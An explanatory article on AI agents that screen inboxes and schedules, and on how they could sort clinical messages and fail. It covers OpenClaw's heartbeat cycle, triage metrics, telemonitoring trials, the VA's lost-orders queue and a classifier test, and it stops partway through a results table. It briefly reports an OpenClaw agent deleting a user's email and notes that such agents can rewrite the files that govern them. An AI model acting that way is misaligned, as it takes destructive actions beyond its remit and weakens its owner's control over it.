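# AI agents that screen messages and schedules in clinical work: why they could be used there and how they can fail

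## What inbox and calendar agents do, and what a clinical inbox contains

An AI agent is a program built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to read and write) that chooses which tools to use and takes several steps towards a goal. An inbox agent monitors someone's incoming email and calendar, picks out whatever seems to need attention, and either tells the owner or handles the matter itself. By the end of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Meta all offered products of roughly this kind to the public.

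Doctors, nurses and other clinicians work through a similar stream every day in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts and that clinicians use to order tests and drugs. Most of what arrives is routine, but somebody has to pick out the few urgent items.

### One cycle of an inbox agent

Unlike a chatbot, an inbox agent has to start work without a user's prompt, so something must trigger it. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent starts up at a set interval, scans its surroundings, checks whether anything needs doing, acts or refers the matter to a person, and then goes dormant until the next round.

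OpenClaw, an open-source program that people reach through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, is the easiest agent to follow through this cycle because its developers publish both the code and the settings. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its timer, called a "heartbeat", fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models, and an outside event can also trigger it early. Each time the timer fires, the program sends the language model a standing instruction to read a short checklist and follow it strictly. In the sample checklist, the agent looks for urgent unread emails and flags anything time-sensitive every half hour, and every two hours it looks for upcoming meetings that need preparation or follow-up.

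To do any of this, the agent needs connectors, which let it read from or write to other systems such as a mailbox, a calendar or a health record. A read-only connector lets the agent see the text of a message, but the agent needs write access to send, delete or book anything.

The agent next judges which messages are important. The sample checklist doesn't define "urgent", so the language model has to infer the meaning from the message and any other information it has about the owner. By contrast, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* says that Gmail identifies important senders by how often the owner writes to them, whether they are in the owner's contacts, and what relationship the messages suggest. Google's examples of items that should appear at the top are a bill due tomorrow and a dentist reminder.

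Memory also affects this judgement. OpenClaw stores what it has learned in plain text files that persist from one session to the next. Lahiri points out that the agent carries forward its own interpretation of older instructions, and that it can change the rules that govern it because it can write to the files that contain them. Memory also costs money. By OpenClaw's figures, a heartbeat that includes the whole conversation history can use about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for one that starts fresh. Owners therefore have a financial reason to let the agent judge new messages without the earlier conversation.

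The cycle can end in silence, a prompt to the owner or an action. Silence is the most common outcome by design. When nothing needs attention, OpenClaw's language model replies with a fixed all-clear code, and the program discards the reply. It also discards any reply that begins or ends with the code if the rest is no longer than 300 characters. A one-line warning that ended with the code by mistake would therefore reach nobody, which is why the documentation tells users to keep the code out of alerts. Users can also miss alerts under the default settings, because the heartbeat runs but sends no message to any outside channel until the owner chooses one.

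OpenClaw lets owners limit the heartbeat to certain hours, such as 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. in one sample setting. With that setting, an email that arrived at 10:05 p.m. would wait almost eleven hours before the agent first read it, which is reasonable for a social message such as a dinner invitation.

### Consumer products in late 2026

The products on sale differ most in what they may do at the end of the cycle. Gmail's AI Inbox does the least. It is a separate view of the mailbox that sorts its contents under "Suggested to-dos" and "Topics to catch up on" (Li, 2026, *'Gmail Live' is a new way to search emails*). The owner can tick off a task or dismiss a suggestion. AI Inbox also drafts replies to emails that need a quick answer, but the owner reviews them, so it is closer to a sorting and drafting aid than to a full agent. By October 2026 Google was extending it to users of Workspace, its paid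 package for organisations, though only to English speakers in the United States (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). People with personal accounts still need a paid AI plan. AI Inbox can draw on other Google apps, including Calendar. Google's separate agent, Gemini Spark, goes further and is designed to ask the owner before sending an email or adding a calendar event.

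OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched inside ChatGPT in September 2026, go further. Each one works on a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month; previously, the cheapest personal plan with access cost $100. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, notes that its reach depends on which accounts the user connects. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include a Dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts, and one that notices a price drop on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the owner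 approves.

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users decide what a Dot may do alone and can pause it at any time. The page also says Dots are available in eligible Healthcare workspaces, so consumer assistants are already fairly close to use in hospitals.

OpenClaw leaves nearly all of these choices to whoever installs it. It can write and run code, install further software and call outside services. These abilities make it very flexible, and they also explain how one OpenClaw agent came to delete a user's email. Even so, OpenClaw had 240,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub by early 2026, a few months after its launch, according to Lahiri.

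### What arrives in a clinical inbox

A clinical inbox is the queue where a clinician receives patient messages, test results, refill requests and system notices. Patients write to it mostly through a patient portal, the website or app where they can also see their results. Some patient messages begin as telephone calls. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work*, a study of US cancer doctors, counts both portal requests for medical advice and calls that staff forwarded to the doctor's inbox.

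Some portals ask patients to sort their own messages first. *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* describes a hospital portal in Ontario with one route for scheduling requests and another for medical questions. This helps, but it doesn't fully separate the two, since a patient who asks for an earlier appointment may well give a new symptom as the reason.

Much of what patients ask for is paperwork. *The Use of E-mail in Primary Care* classified 1,282 emails that patients sent to two Portuguese family doctors in the second half of 2021. Of these, 35 percent concerned prescriptions or test results, another 15 percent were administrative, and 12 percent asked for a prescription renewal. The sample is small and probably unusual, because nearly all the patients whose education level was known had a university education. But in the United States, Escribe and colleagues similarly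 found in 2022 that more than 30 percent of the messages patients start are administrative. The Portuguese doctors also received 1,985 emails from other professionals and institutions, more than they received from patients, so an agent that handled only patient messages would leave much of their email untouched.

Messages also come in threads. *Taming the In-Basket* counted 342,990 messages across 87,504 portal encounters in a year of records from academic internal medicine clinics, or about four per encounter, including notes that staff wrote to one another. A message like "Still no better" means little without the earlier messages, so an agent has to read the thread, and often the chart too, before it can judge how urgent the latest message is.

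People currently sort the messages. In many clinics, portal messages go first to a shared pool, where a nurse or medical assistant answers what they can and passes the rest to the doctor. The oncology study left out messages that another clinician completed from a pool, so its counts cover only the doctors' share and understate how many messages patients send.

Clinicians do not always handle the messages that reach them in order of urgency. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* reports interviews with 11 clinicians at MedStar Health, a US health system. Their inbox had a "Priority Items" section to which colleagues, but not patients, could send urgent matters such as critical laboratory values. Most of the clinicians said they would typically look there first. Outside that section, six of the 11 did not prioritise. They had no time to survey the whole inbox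 and would have to deal with every message eventually, so they worked from top to bottom or from bottom to top. "As they come in, I just do them," one of them said. Interviews with 11 people in one organisation cannot establish how common this habit is, but they show that the alternative to an agent may be plain order of arrival, which is easier to improve on than sorting by a careful nurse.

### How the volume has grown

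Jane Long and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a national analysis of patient messaging in *JAMA* in June 2026. It covered about 8 billion contacts between patients and care teams from January 2020 to December 2025. The data came from Epic Cosmos, which pools records from hospitals and clinics that use software by Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that active patients sent an average of 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153 percent. Over the same years, office visits rose 17 percent, from 2.37 to 2.77 per patient, and telephone calls fell 6 percent, so patients were evidently sending messages in addition to visiting, not as a substitute.

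At the 2025 rate, a practice with 2,000 active patients would receive about 5,000 messages a year from them, or 20 per working day, if they wrote only to that practice. Test results, pharmacy requests and system notices would be extra.

Press accounts of the study disagree about the increase in messages and the size of the sample. Several quote a rise from 2.2 to 5.4 messages a year, and Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds* gives that rise as 153 percent. The 2.2 and 5.4 figures cover only patients who sent messages, and their increase was 146 percent. *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery* (2026), a news item by AONL, an organisation of US nurse leaders, reports data from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinicians. NYU Langone Health, the authors' own institution, says 47,100 clinics. The institution is the better authority, and AONL's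 item also names the wrong journal. A total of 47,100 clinicians would also mean about 23 per hospital, which is implausibly few.

Message use varies considerably among patients. Only 30 percent of active patients sent a message in the first three months of 2025. The share was 36.7 percent in the least socially vulnerable quarter of neighbourhoods and 25.2 percent in the most vulnerable quarter. An agent that reads portal messages does not directly help patients who don't send them.

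Message volume has also grown outside the United States and in systems other than Epic. *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices* found that the median practice handled 42 email consultations in 2019 and 3,669 in 2025. Telephone consultations there also more than doubled.

### Measuring how well an agent sorts

Triage means sorting patients or messages by how soon they need attention. To score an agent's triage, researchers need an independent judgment of how urgent each message is, usually from clinicians who read it without time pressure. In a hypothetical example, 100 messages arrive, the clinicians judge 10 urgent, and the agent flags 17.

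| Clinicians' verdict | Agent flags it | Agent leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Urgent | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not urgent | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent items that the agent flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-urgent items that it leaves unflagged, here 81 of 90, or 90 percent. Under-triage means rating an item as less urgent than it is, as the agent did with the two urgent messages it did not flag. Over-triage means rating an item as more urgent than it is, as the agent did with the nine routine messages it flagged. If a clinic uses several levels, such as "today", "this week" and "routine", an error in either direction can span one or more levels.

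The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide to how well an agent works. This agent got 89 of 100 messages right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 90 right and miss every urgent message. The choice of denominator can also make an agent look better, because the two urgent messages this agent missed are 2 percent of all messages but 20 percent of the urgent ones.

There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. An agent that flags more freely catches more urgent messages but also bothers the clinician with more routine ones. At the extreme, it flags everything and no longer sorts the inbox. How much of a burden false flags are at a given specificity depends on how rare urgent messages are. If sensitivity stays at 80 percent and specificity at 90 percent, but only 10 messages in 1,000 are urgent, the agent catches eight urgent messages, misses two, and wrongly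 flags 99 of the 990 routine ones. The clinician then opens 107 flagged messages to find the eight urgent ones, or about one in 13.

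## Why the same kind of agent could work in clinics, and where the likeness ends

An inbox agent suits a clinic for much the same reasons it suits a busy person's email. In both settings, trivial items are mixed with important ones, the reader is short of time, the information needed to judge an item's urgency is in other systems, and there is someone the agent can alert.

### The case for using agents in clinics

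Clinics already treat sorting messages as a separate job. The endocrinology division at Duke, a university health system in North Carolina, receives hundreds of portal messages a week, many of them administrative, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. These used to go straight to doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. The division then set up a team of nurses to sort every message first, which reduced the load on doctors but moved a large share of the work to the nurses. An agent could in principle do part of the sorting without making the medical decisions that follow.

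Clinicians also have a strong reason to want such an agent. In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use "digital servitude" to mean the attention that clinicians lose to fragmented systems and repetitive digital work. OpenClaw's promise to clear the inbox, send emails and manage the calendar is aimed at this problem. In *Can Healthcare Providers “Claw” Their Way Out of Their Administrative Burdens?*, a column from Mayo Clinic's digital health arm, Halamka and Cerrato find it easy to see why overwhelmed healthcare providers would be attracted to it, but they also warn of serious security risks.

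The third similarity is scattered context, and it gives agents their clearest advantage over older software. If a patient writes "Still dizzy on the new tablets," a nurse judging the message needs the medication list, recent blood pressure readings and the note from the visit at which the doctor prescribed the tablets. A keyword filter detects only the word "dizzy", but an agent can look up those records before it decides. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 223 studies, lists this ability to combine a patient's fragmented records among the main reasons to use agents in medicine.

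A clinic is often better able to answer an agent's prompts than the owner of a private mailbox. The owner may be asleep or on a plane when a prompt arrives, whereas many clinics have a nurse pool during the day and a doctor on call at night. Healthcare also already separates recommending, authorising and carrying out an action. An agent can stop at the recommendation and leave a licensed clinician responsible for the decision, which Xu and colleagues describe as the usual arrangement.

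An agent could therefore plausibly do the sorting. It is harder to say whether patients would be healthier as a result, but researchers have spent two decades testing something similar in heart-failure care.

### What happened when hospitals monitored heart failure from a distance

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the body. Patients often gain weight or become breathless before they need to be hospitalized, so doctors hoped that daily reports from home would let them treat patients early.

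Tele-HF, a large American trial, tested daily telephone monitoring on 1,653 patients who had recently been in hospital. Half received usual care. The other half were asked to telephone an automated voice system every day and answer questions about their symptoms and weight, and clinicians reviewed the answers. The monitoring made no detectable difference to how many patients died or returned to hospital. *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure* reports that 52.3 percent of the monitored patients had done so within 180 days, compared with 51.5 percent of the others.

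One explanation is that the data overwhelmed the staff. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Days to Minutes* that the average monitored patient produced 35 alerts in six months that required staff to make contact, or almost 29,000 alerts across all 826 monitored patients. The trial also had no set procedure for how staff should respond to each signal. This explanation strongly supports the case for an agent, but it may be biased, since Kim, Kung and colleagues work for the company that built Sentinel, an agent for sorting readings from home devices.

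*Telemedicine in heart failure* gives a different reason. Of the patients who were supposed to call in, 14 percent never did, and only about half used the system more than three times a week. The review suggests that people lost interest because they were talking to a machine and had no direct contact with their care team. According to the review, weight may also be a poor warning sign. In another trial, WISH, adherence averaged 75 percent, but sending patients' weight to the clinic made no difference to their outcomes. The investigators in a third trial, BEAT-HF, also conceded that changes in weight and symptoms may not give adequate warning.

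These explanations are compatible, because patients who did call could have produced too many alerts while others produced no information. An agent that sorted alerts better would help with the excess, but it would not help the patients who never called, and it could not find a warning in a measurement that doesn't contain one.

The German trial TIM-HF2, which ran from 2013 to 2018, had a much better result. Patients sent daily readings to a telemedical centre where doctors were on duty around the clock. The staff had a response plan and could change a patient's medication quickly. Deaths from any cause were 30 percent lower than under usual care (hazard ratio 0.70, 95 percent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), though the interval is wide and compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 4 to 50 percent. Patients also spent 20 percent fewer days in hospital for unplanned reasons. *Digital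 Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure* attributes the success to the whole arrangement, of which data collection was only one part.

Having doctors respond day and night may not be enough to make monitoring work. The first TIM-HF trial, which ran from 2008 to 2010, used the same kind of centre, with heart-failure specialists and nurses also on duty 24 hours a day, but *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* describes its effect on deaths as neutral. A later analysis suggested that some groups of patients benefited more than others, so the choice of patients probably matters as well as the staffing. A year after the monitoring in TIM-HF2 stopped, the investigators could no longer demonstrate its benefit, according to *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure*. The German network that paper evaluates did not reduce deaths over 33 months. Across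 32 trials with 13,294 patients, *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* found inconsistent effects on deaths and on readmissions for heart failure.

None of these trials tested an AI agent, and weights and blood pressures are much more uniform than messages. Still, the trials are the best evidence available on what happens when a clinic collects more signals from patients at home. In the successful trial, people had the time and authority to act on the signals. An agent that flags a message at two in the morning achieves little if nobody reads the flag until nine. Kim and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which mortality was lowest where staff intervened within a day of a change in vital signs, which also suggests that the response is what matters.

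Researchers are now bringing agents into the same field. Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* announces a group of US sites that will test agents designed to help patients with heart failure.

### What hospitals have deployed

One of the existing systems most similar to a clinical inbox agent is an AI voice agent that takes phone calls at Duke Cancer Institute. The agent, called Sage and built by Ellipsis Health, collects information from callers and filters out requests that are not clinical. In a pilot, it cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses from 75 percent to 26 percent, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*. Hughes (2026) reported on December 3, in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, that the institute was extending the agent to all eight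 of its North Carolina locations. Duke expects it to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs.

These figures measure workload. Of every 100 callers, 49 who would previously have reached a nurse directly now don't, and the system's safety depends on how many of those 49 had a symptom that a nurse should have heard about. The pilot figures that Yesil, a physician, reports don't include that number. He warns that fewer calls are not evidence of safer decisions, and gives the example of a low-grade fever, which sounds minor but can signal a life-threatening infection in someone on chemotherapy. He recommends that hospitals track how accurately the agent escalates calls and what happens to the patients afterwards.

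Duke University's stated standard for such tools is stricter than a reduction in calls. The university's *Duke’s Human Approach to AI in Health Care* quotes a staff member asking whether a tool for prioritising patient messages will "actually reduce workload without introducing errors". The pilot figures show a reduction in workload, but not whether errors were introduced.

*Agentic AI in Dermatology* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Ochsner Health, a health system based in Louisiana, that continuously work through primary-care doctors' panels, the lists of patients each doctor is responsible for. The agents contact patients who are due for a screening test, laboratory monitoring or follow-up after a hospital stay. This resembles the heartbeat of a consumer agent, but an agent that starts from the panel can also find patients who have not been in touch for a year, whereas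 an inbox agent can only react to people who write. This is a considerable advantage, since most patients in the NYU Langone data sent no message in early 2025.

Other hospitals are at an earlier stage. Chu and colleagues describe a plan at Duke Health for cardiology agents that would handle scheduling requests and connect patients with clinical trials. They also describe a pilot at Oxford University Hospitals, where agents summarise cancer patients' charts and draft treatment plans for a meeting of specialists. In October 2026, the records company Epic was exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Such agents would go well beyond sorting and take part in care itself.

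Chu and colleagues fairly say that such early projects demonstrate feasibility, but their paper gives no results for patients from any of them. The research literature has the same gap. Of the 223 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 103 relied mainly on benchmarks (standardised test sets), 38 relied mainly on simulations, and another 30 used old patient records. Only six were pilots in working clinics and six were prospective studies, which follow a plan fixed in advance and involve real patients. Their search ended in October 2025, and the field has moved quickly since. Even so, in November 2026 *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) still found that researchers had done relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

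### Where the likeness ends

The owner of a mailbox chooses the agent, knows what matters, and suffers if something goes wrong. In a clinic, by contrast, a hospital buys the agent, a clinician receives its prompts, and a patient who may not know it exists bears the consequences of a missed message. The usual protection for consumers, being able to stop using software that serves them badly, is therefore weak in a clinic.

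Clinics also find out about an agent's mistakes much later than email users do. Someone whose email agent hides a flight change will find out at the airport at the latest. But if a clinical agent files a message about black stools (a possible sign of internal bleeding) under "routine", the patient may go to an emergency department run by a different organisation. The clinic may not hear of it for weeks, if ever, and nothing in its inbox will look wrong in the meantime.

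This delay also distorts the feedback that a clinic would use to improve its agent. Clinicians notice over-triage as soon as they open a flagged message and find a question about parking. They rarely notice under-triage, because an urgent message that wasn't flagged sits lower in the list and looks like the messages around it. A clinic that adjusts its agent in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms, and will tend to make the agent flag fewer messages and miss more urgent ones.

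Some of the clues that work for email, such as how often the owner writes to a sender, are useless or misleading in a clinic. A patient who exchanges messages with the doctor every week may be stable, while one who writes for the first time in three years may have chest pain. Patients are also poor judges of their own urgency because they are ill, often frightened, and not trained to know which details matter. A colleague who needs an answer by noon usually says so in the first line, but a patient may mention the important symptom last, or apologise for bothering the doctor with it.

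Some actions are also irreversible. Chu and colleagues propose that clinics decide which tasks to delegate based on their clinical risk and whether staff can reverse them. They consider low-risk, reversible tasks ready for pilots, but recommend closer human oversight for tasks that are either risky or irreversible. For now, they recommend largely keeping agents from performing tasks that are both, such as ordering medication.

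This scheme is sensible, but sorting is hard to place in it. Sorting is reversible in the software, where a nurse can easily drag a message from "routine" to "urgent", but hours of delay may have irreversible effects on the patient. A clinic that looked only at what the agent can do in the record would conclude that a sorting agent was harmless.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) avoids this error when it classifies skills, the add-on instructions and tools that extend what an agent can do. It rates each skill's clinical impact separately from its autonomy, because patients can be harmed even when an agent has few tools and little freedom to act. An agent with read-only access to an inbox is one example. The impact rating runs from "none" through "informs" and "influences" to "drives", according to how much the output shapes decisions about someone's health.

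### How sorting becomes a clinical act

Xu and colleagues offer a scale that helps show when sorting stops being office work. It has four tiers of risk, from R0 to R3, ordered by potential harm to patients. For example, a patient on chemotherapy might write to a cancer clinic, "Could I come on Friday instead of Monday? I've felt a bit hot since last night." An agent could handle this message in ways that fall into any of the four tiers.

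| Tier | What the tier covers | What the agent does with the message |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Administrative and operational tasks | Moves it to the scheduling desk's queue |
| R1 | Information for patients | Replies with the clinic's standard advice on fever |
| R2 | Support for clinical decisions | Ranks it for the nurse who will read it |
| R3 | Direct intervention or time-critical action | Decides alone whether to page the doctor on call |

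The danger is easiest to miss in the first row. If the patient had written only the first sentence, moving the message to the scheduling desk would be ordinary R0 work, and the worst outcome would be an inconvenient appointment. The second sentence turns the same move into a bad clinical decision, because it treats a possible fever as something that can wait.

The tier therefore depends on what the message contains, which nobody knows until someone or something has read it. This undermines the most obvious safety measure, confining an agent to administrative work. Xu and colleagues write that the main risks in hospital administration are operational and legal, not clinical. That is reasonable for billing codes or operating-room timetables, but much less so for any queue to which patients write in their own words, even one labelled "scheduling".

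Duke's telephone agent faces the same difficulty. It must decide which calls are clinical in order to filter out the rest, even though filtering sounds like an administrative task. Ellipsis Health moved further up the scale in April 2026, before Duke's wider rollout, when it announced a partnership with Clearstep, which makes symptom-checking software. It said that Sage could now handle "real-time symptom assessment" as well as routine outreach. For customers who turn on symptom assessment, Sage does R2 work openly.

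Clinics can treat the first reading of any free-text message as clinical work, and test and supervise the agent accordingly. Or they can restrict the agent to items with predictable content, such as system notices and automated reminders, and leave patients' messages to people. The second option is safer but gives up most of the benefit, because patients' messages are the part of the inbox that has grown so fast.

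Xu and colleagues pair the risk tiers with four levels of autonomy. At A0 the agent only suggests. At A1 it writes drafts that a person must approve before use. At A2 it can act, but it must pass automatic checks and get a person's authorisation for sensitive steps. At A3 it completes whole tasks alone within a defined area. They recommend stricter controls at each level, up to live supervision and an immediate stop mechanism at A3. The scheme associates A2 only with tiers R1 to R3, yet the survey places hospital administration, which is R0 by definition, at A2. One could argue in its defence that a task stops being purely administrative once software can carry it out, which seems right for scheduling in a cancer clinic.

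### Initiative and restraint

Lee, Wang and Kho (2026) argue in *OpenClaw and the Automation of Medical Artificial Intelligence* that the problem extends beyond any particular task. The qualities that made OpenClaw popular, which are initiative, persistence and a readiness to act without being asked, are valuable in office work. Clinical systems, they say, are built around constraint, verification and escalation, which means passing a doubtful case to someone more senior. They call this mismatch the "autonomy paradox", meaning that the better an agent is by the standards of productivity software, the less it suits a clinic.

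To support this, they cite the security flaws found in OpenClaw and its add-ons, and the difficulty a project without a company behind it would have complying with American and European law. They conclude that, for now, hospitals should use such agents only in research and administration. Before an agent deals with patients, they want its execution to be deterministic (the same input always produces the same action) or at least tightly constrained. They also want controls on what it may do, built-in audit records, human supervision, and what they call causal grounding.

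The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Malicious add-ons and missing contracts are good reasons to keep OpenClaw out of a hospital, but they are little evidence that initiative itself is harmful in medicine. A company could sell an agent that takes as much initiative but has better security and a signed contract. Medicine also values a certain kind of initiative. The doctors in TIM-HF2 did not wait for patients to call, and Ochsner's agents are useful because they contact people who have not asked for anything.

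The argument would be better if it separated initiative in noticing problems from initiative in acting on them. An agent that searches the record unprompted for an overlooked blood result and then tells a nurse shows the first kind, and escalates as clinical practice requires. An agent that finds the result and changes the dose shows the second. Consumer products tend to combine the two, but a clinic would want plenty of initiative in noticing problems and very little in acting on them.

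The cancer patient's message also raises a problem for the advice to stay with administrative work for now. If patients mention symptoms when they ask for appointments, administrative use carries clinical risk too, and an agent there may get less scrutiny because people assume there is no such risk.

Zhai and colleagues share a similar worry about autonomy but propose a more hopeful design, the "AI Resident", named after the resident physician, a doctor in training who prepares cases for a senior colleague to check. The agent would prepare bounded packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review, rather than try to do as much as possible alone. It would follow a set protocol and link each piece of information to its source.

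For a refill request, for example, the agent could find the current dose, the date of the last prescription and the blood test that the clinic's protocol requires, then draft the renewal with a link to each. The doctor would check and sign the draft. This is A1, drafting for approval, on Xu and colleagues' scale. It addresses two of Lee and colleagues' demands, since the protocol limits what the agent does and the links record its sources.

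Zhai and colleagues also want "cognitive friction" at high-risk transitions, which means deliberately slowing certain steps, for instance by requiring the doctor to open an abnormal kidney test before approving a drug that the kidneys clear. Consumer software designers usually aim for the opposite and treat every extra click as a defect.

The proposal is an opinion piece, and its central claim, that doctors can save time by checking an agent's work instead of doing it themselves, is untested. The doctor gains nothing if checking a package takes nearly as long as doing the work, and probably hasn't checked anything if the check takes two seconds. The comparison with a human resident is also generous to the software. A supervisor learns over months where a resident is weak, and one resident's bad habit affects only that resident's patients, whereas an agent's weakness can affect every patient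 in the health system on the same day. Chu and colleagues raise a related concern that flawed components could widen disparities in care between groups of patients on a large scale, and that automation would make those disparities hard to see.

Before the AI Resident can prepare a package of low-risk work, something still has to decide that the work is low-risk. This is easy for a refill request that reads "Same tablets as usual, please". If the request reads "Same tablets please, though I've been fainting a bit", the agent must detect the mention of fainting before it opens the refill protocol.

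## Urgent messages that the agent misses

An agent that can detect a mention of fainting in a refill request can still fail the patient if it doesn't receive the full message or if no one at work receives its warning.

### Five places to lose one message

Suppose a man who had a knee replaced nine days ago writes to his surgeon through the patient portal late on a Friday: "Is it all right to fly on Tuesday? Photo attached." The photo shows a red, swollen calf. He could have a blood clot, and part of it could travel to his lungs, so somebody should examine him the same day.

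The connector is the first point where the patient's message can be lost. The hospital connected the agent to the surgeon's own inbox, but messages from recent surgical patients go to a folder that the nurses share, and nobody added that folder. The agent reports no error because it cannot detect messages in a folder it cannot open.

If the connector does cover the folder, it may pass on the text without the attachment, so the agent receives only a question about air travel. The classifier, the part of the agent that rates urgency, would then reasonably call the message routine. It might also do so if the patient had described his swollen calf in words, since some swelling is normal after knee surgery. If the agent has run for a long time, context compaction (automatic summarising of its earlier working text) may also have dropped the instruction to treat such swelling as urgent.

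Even if the classifier correctly flags a message as urgent, the alert may go to a surgeon who began two weeks' leave at noon. If it goes to a colleague on duty instead, they may not open it until Monday, perhaps because of alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many unimportant ones.

Steps that each look reliable can together lose many urgent messages. If five independent steps each keep 98 percent of urgent messages, only 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, get through all five, and the clinic loses 96 of every 1,000. To keep 98 percent overall, each step would have to keep 99.6 percent. If one of the five is a classifier that catches only 85.5 percent and the other four still keep 98 percent, the share that gets through falls to about 79 percent.

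In practice, message losses are unlikely to be independent. If the connector doesn't cover a folder, the agent misses every message in it, week after week, while the rest of the hospital has no problem. An average across the hospital would hide this.

Most studies of urgent-message detection test only the classifier. Researchers give the software a file of messages that have already arrived, so they don't test for problems with folders, attachments or holiday rotas. The reported sensitivity is the most a clinic could expect from its whole message-handling process, unless people catch urgent messages that the agent misses.

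Some messages also get through the classifier without a label. Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process* describes a system that handled nearly 5 million messages over five months in 2023. It labelled about three-quarters of them, which left well over a million unlabelled. Regional staff resolved 1.5 million messages before they reached a doctor's inbox. The research paper on the system, *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, lists unlabelled messages and messages with several topics among the problems still to solve. An unlabelled message does little harm if it stays in the doctor's inbox, but it can do a great deal if the software puts it somewhere nobody looks, as happened at a US veterans' hospital where no AI was involved.

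### The unknown queue

In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, to a new electronic health record made by Cerner. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes how thousands of orders for care disappeared after the switch.

A doctor who ordered a scan or a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The list included locations that the software had not linked to that type of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the software accepted the signature, showed the order as successful, and moved it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The software did not warn the doctor or send the order to the department that should have done the work, and hospital staff could not see the queue.

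By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, 77 percent of them for radiology. The hospital discovered the problem because patients asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. A technician reported the missing orders four days after the system went live, and the next day Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 of them.

VA clinicians later carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases of harm. They rated 95 as minor, 52 as moderate and two as major. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled it, and the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand. One of the cases rated minor was a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who waited 14 months for an appointment.

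The VA's Deputy Secretary disputed parts of the investigation and blamed mainly human error, such as data entry mistakes. VA OIG replied that the new system had accepted invalid orders and made them look successful, whereas the old one had warned the doctor and blocked the signature. The inspectors have the better argument, because software will keep producing the same error if it offers an invalid choice and then confirms it. The repairs were slow. Cerner removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. In June 2022 a VA official said the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

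An inbox agent could create a similar queue by moving messages to a folder that no one is assigned to read. Its errors would be harder to repair in one respect, because the messages it wrongly labels as routine are scattered among thousands that really are routine. The lost orders were all in one place, so staff could count and re-enter them once they knew where to look.

### A test on 2,000 real messages

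Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested the classifier step on 2,000 text messages that 1,679 patients sent to their care network between January 2023 and November 2025. The patients were in Virginia, Washington and Ohio and had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes.

Three physicians judged whether each message showed a hazard, such as a heart symptom, a child's overdose or a complication of pregnancy. They did not see the software's output or, at first, each other's labels. A majority vote or a senior physician settled disagreements. The three agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They found hazards in 165 messages, or 8.25 percent.

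The team then ran thirteen configurations on the same messages. Four came from a decision-support system that the network already used, and three were simpler methods. The other six were language models told to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. Three of these six also received eight similar messages with the physicians' labels as examples.

| Configuration | Hazards caught, of 165 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
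|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword and pattern rules | 10 | 6.1% | 98.3% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 160 | 97.0% | 9.3% |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | 70 | 42.4% | 72.4% |
| Network's system: hazard classifier | 11 | 6.7% | 97.2% |
| Network's system: action recommender | 70 | 42.4% | 80.2% |
| Network's system: controller set for sensitivity | 4 | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| Network's system: controller set for reward | 154 | 93.3% | 8.8% |
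| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 29.7% | 87.1% |
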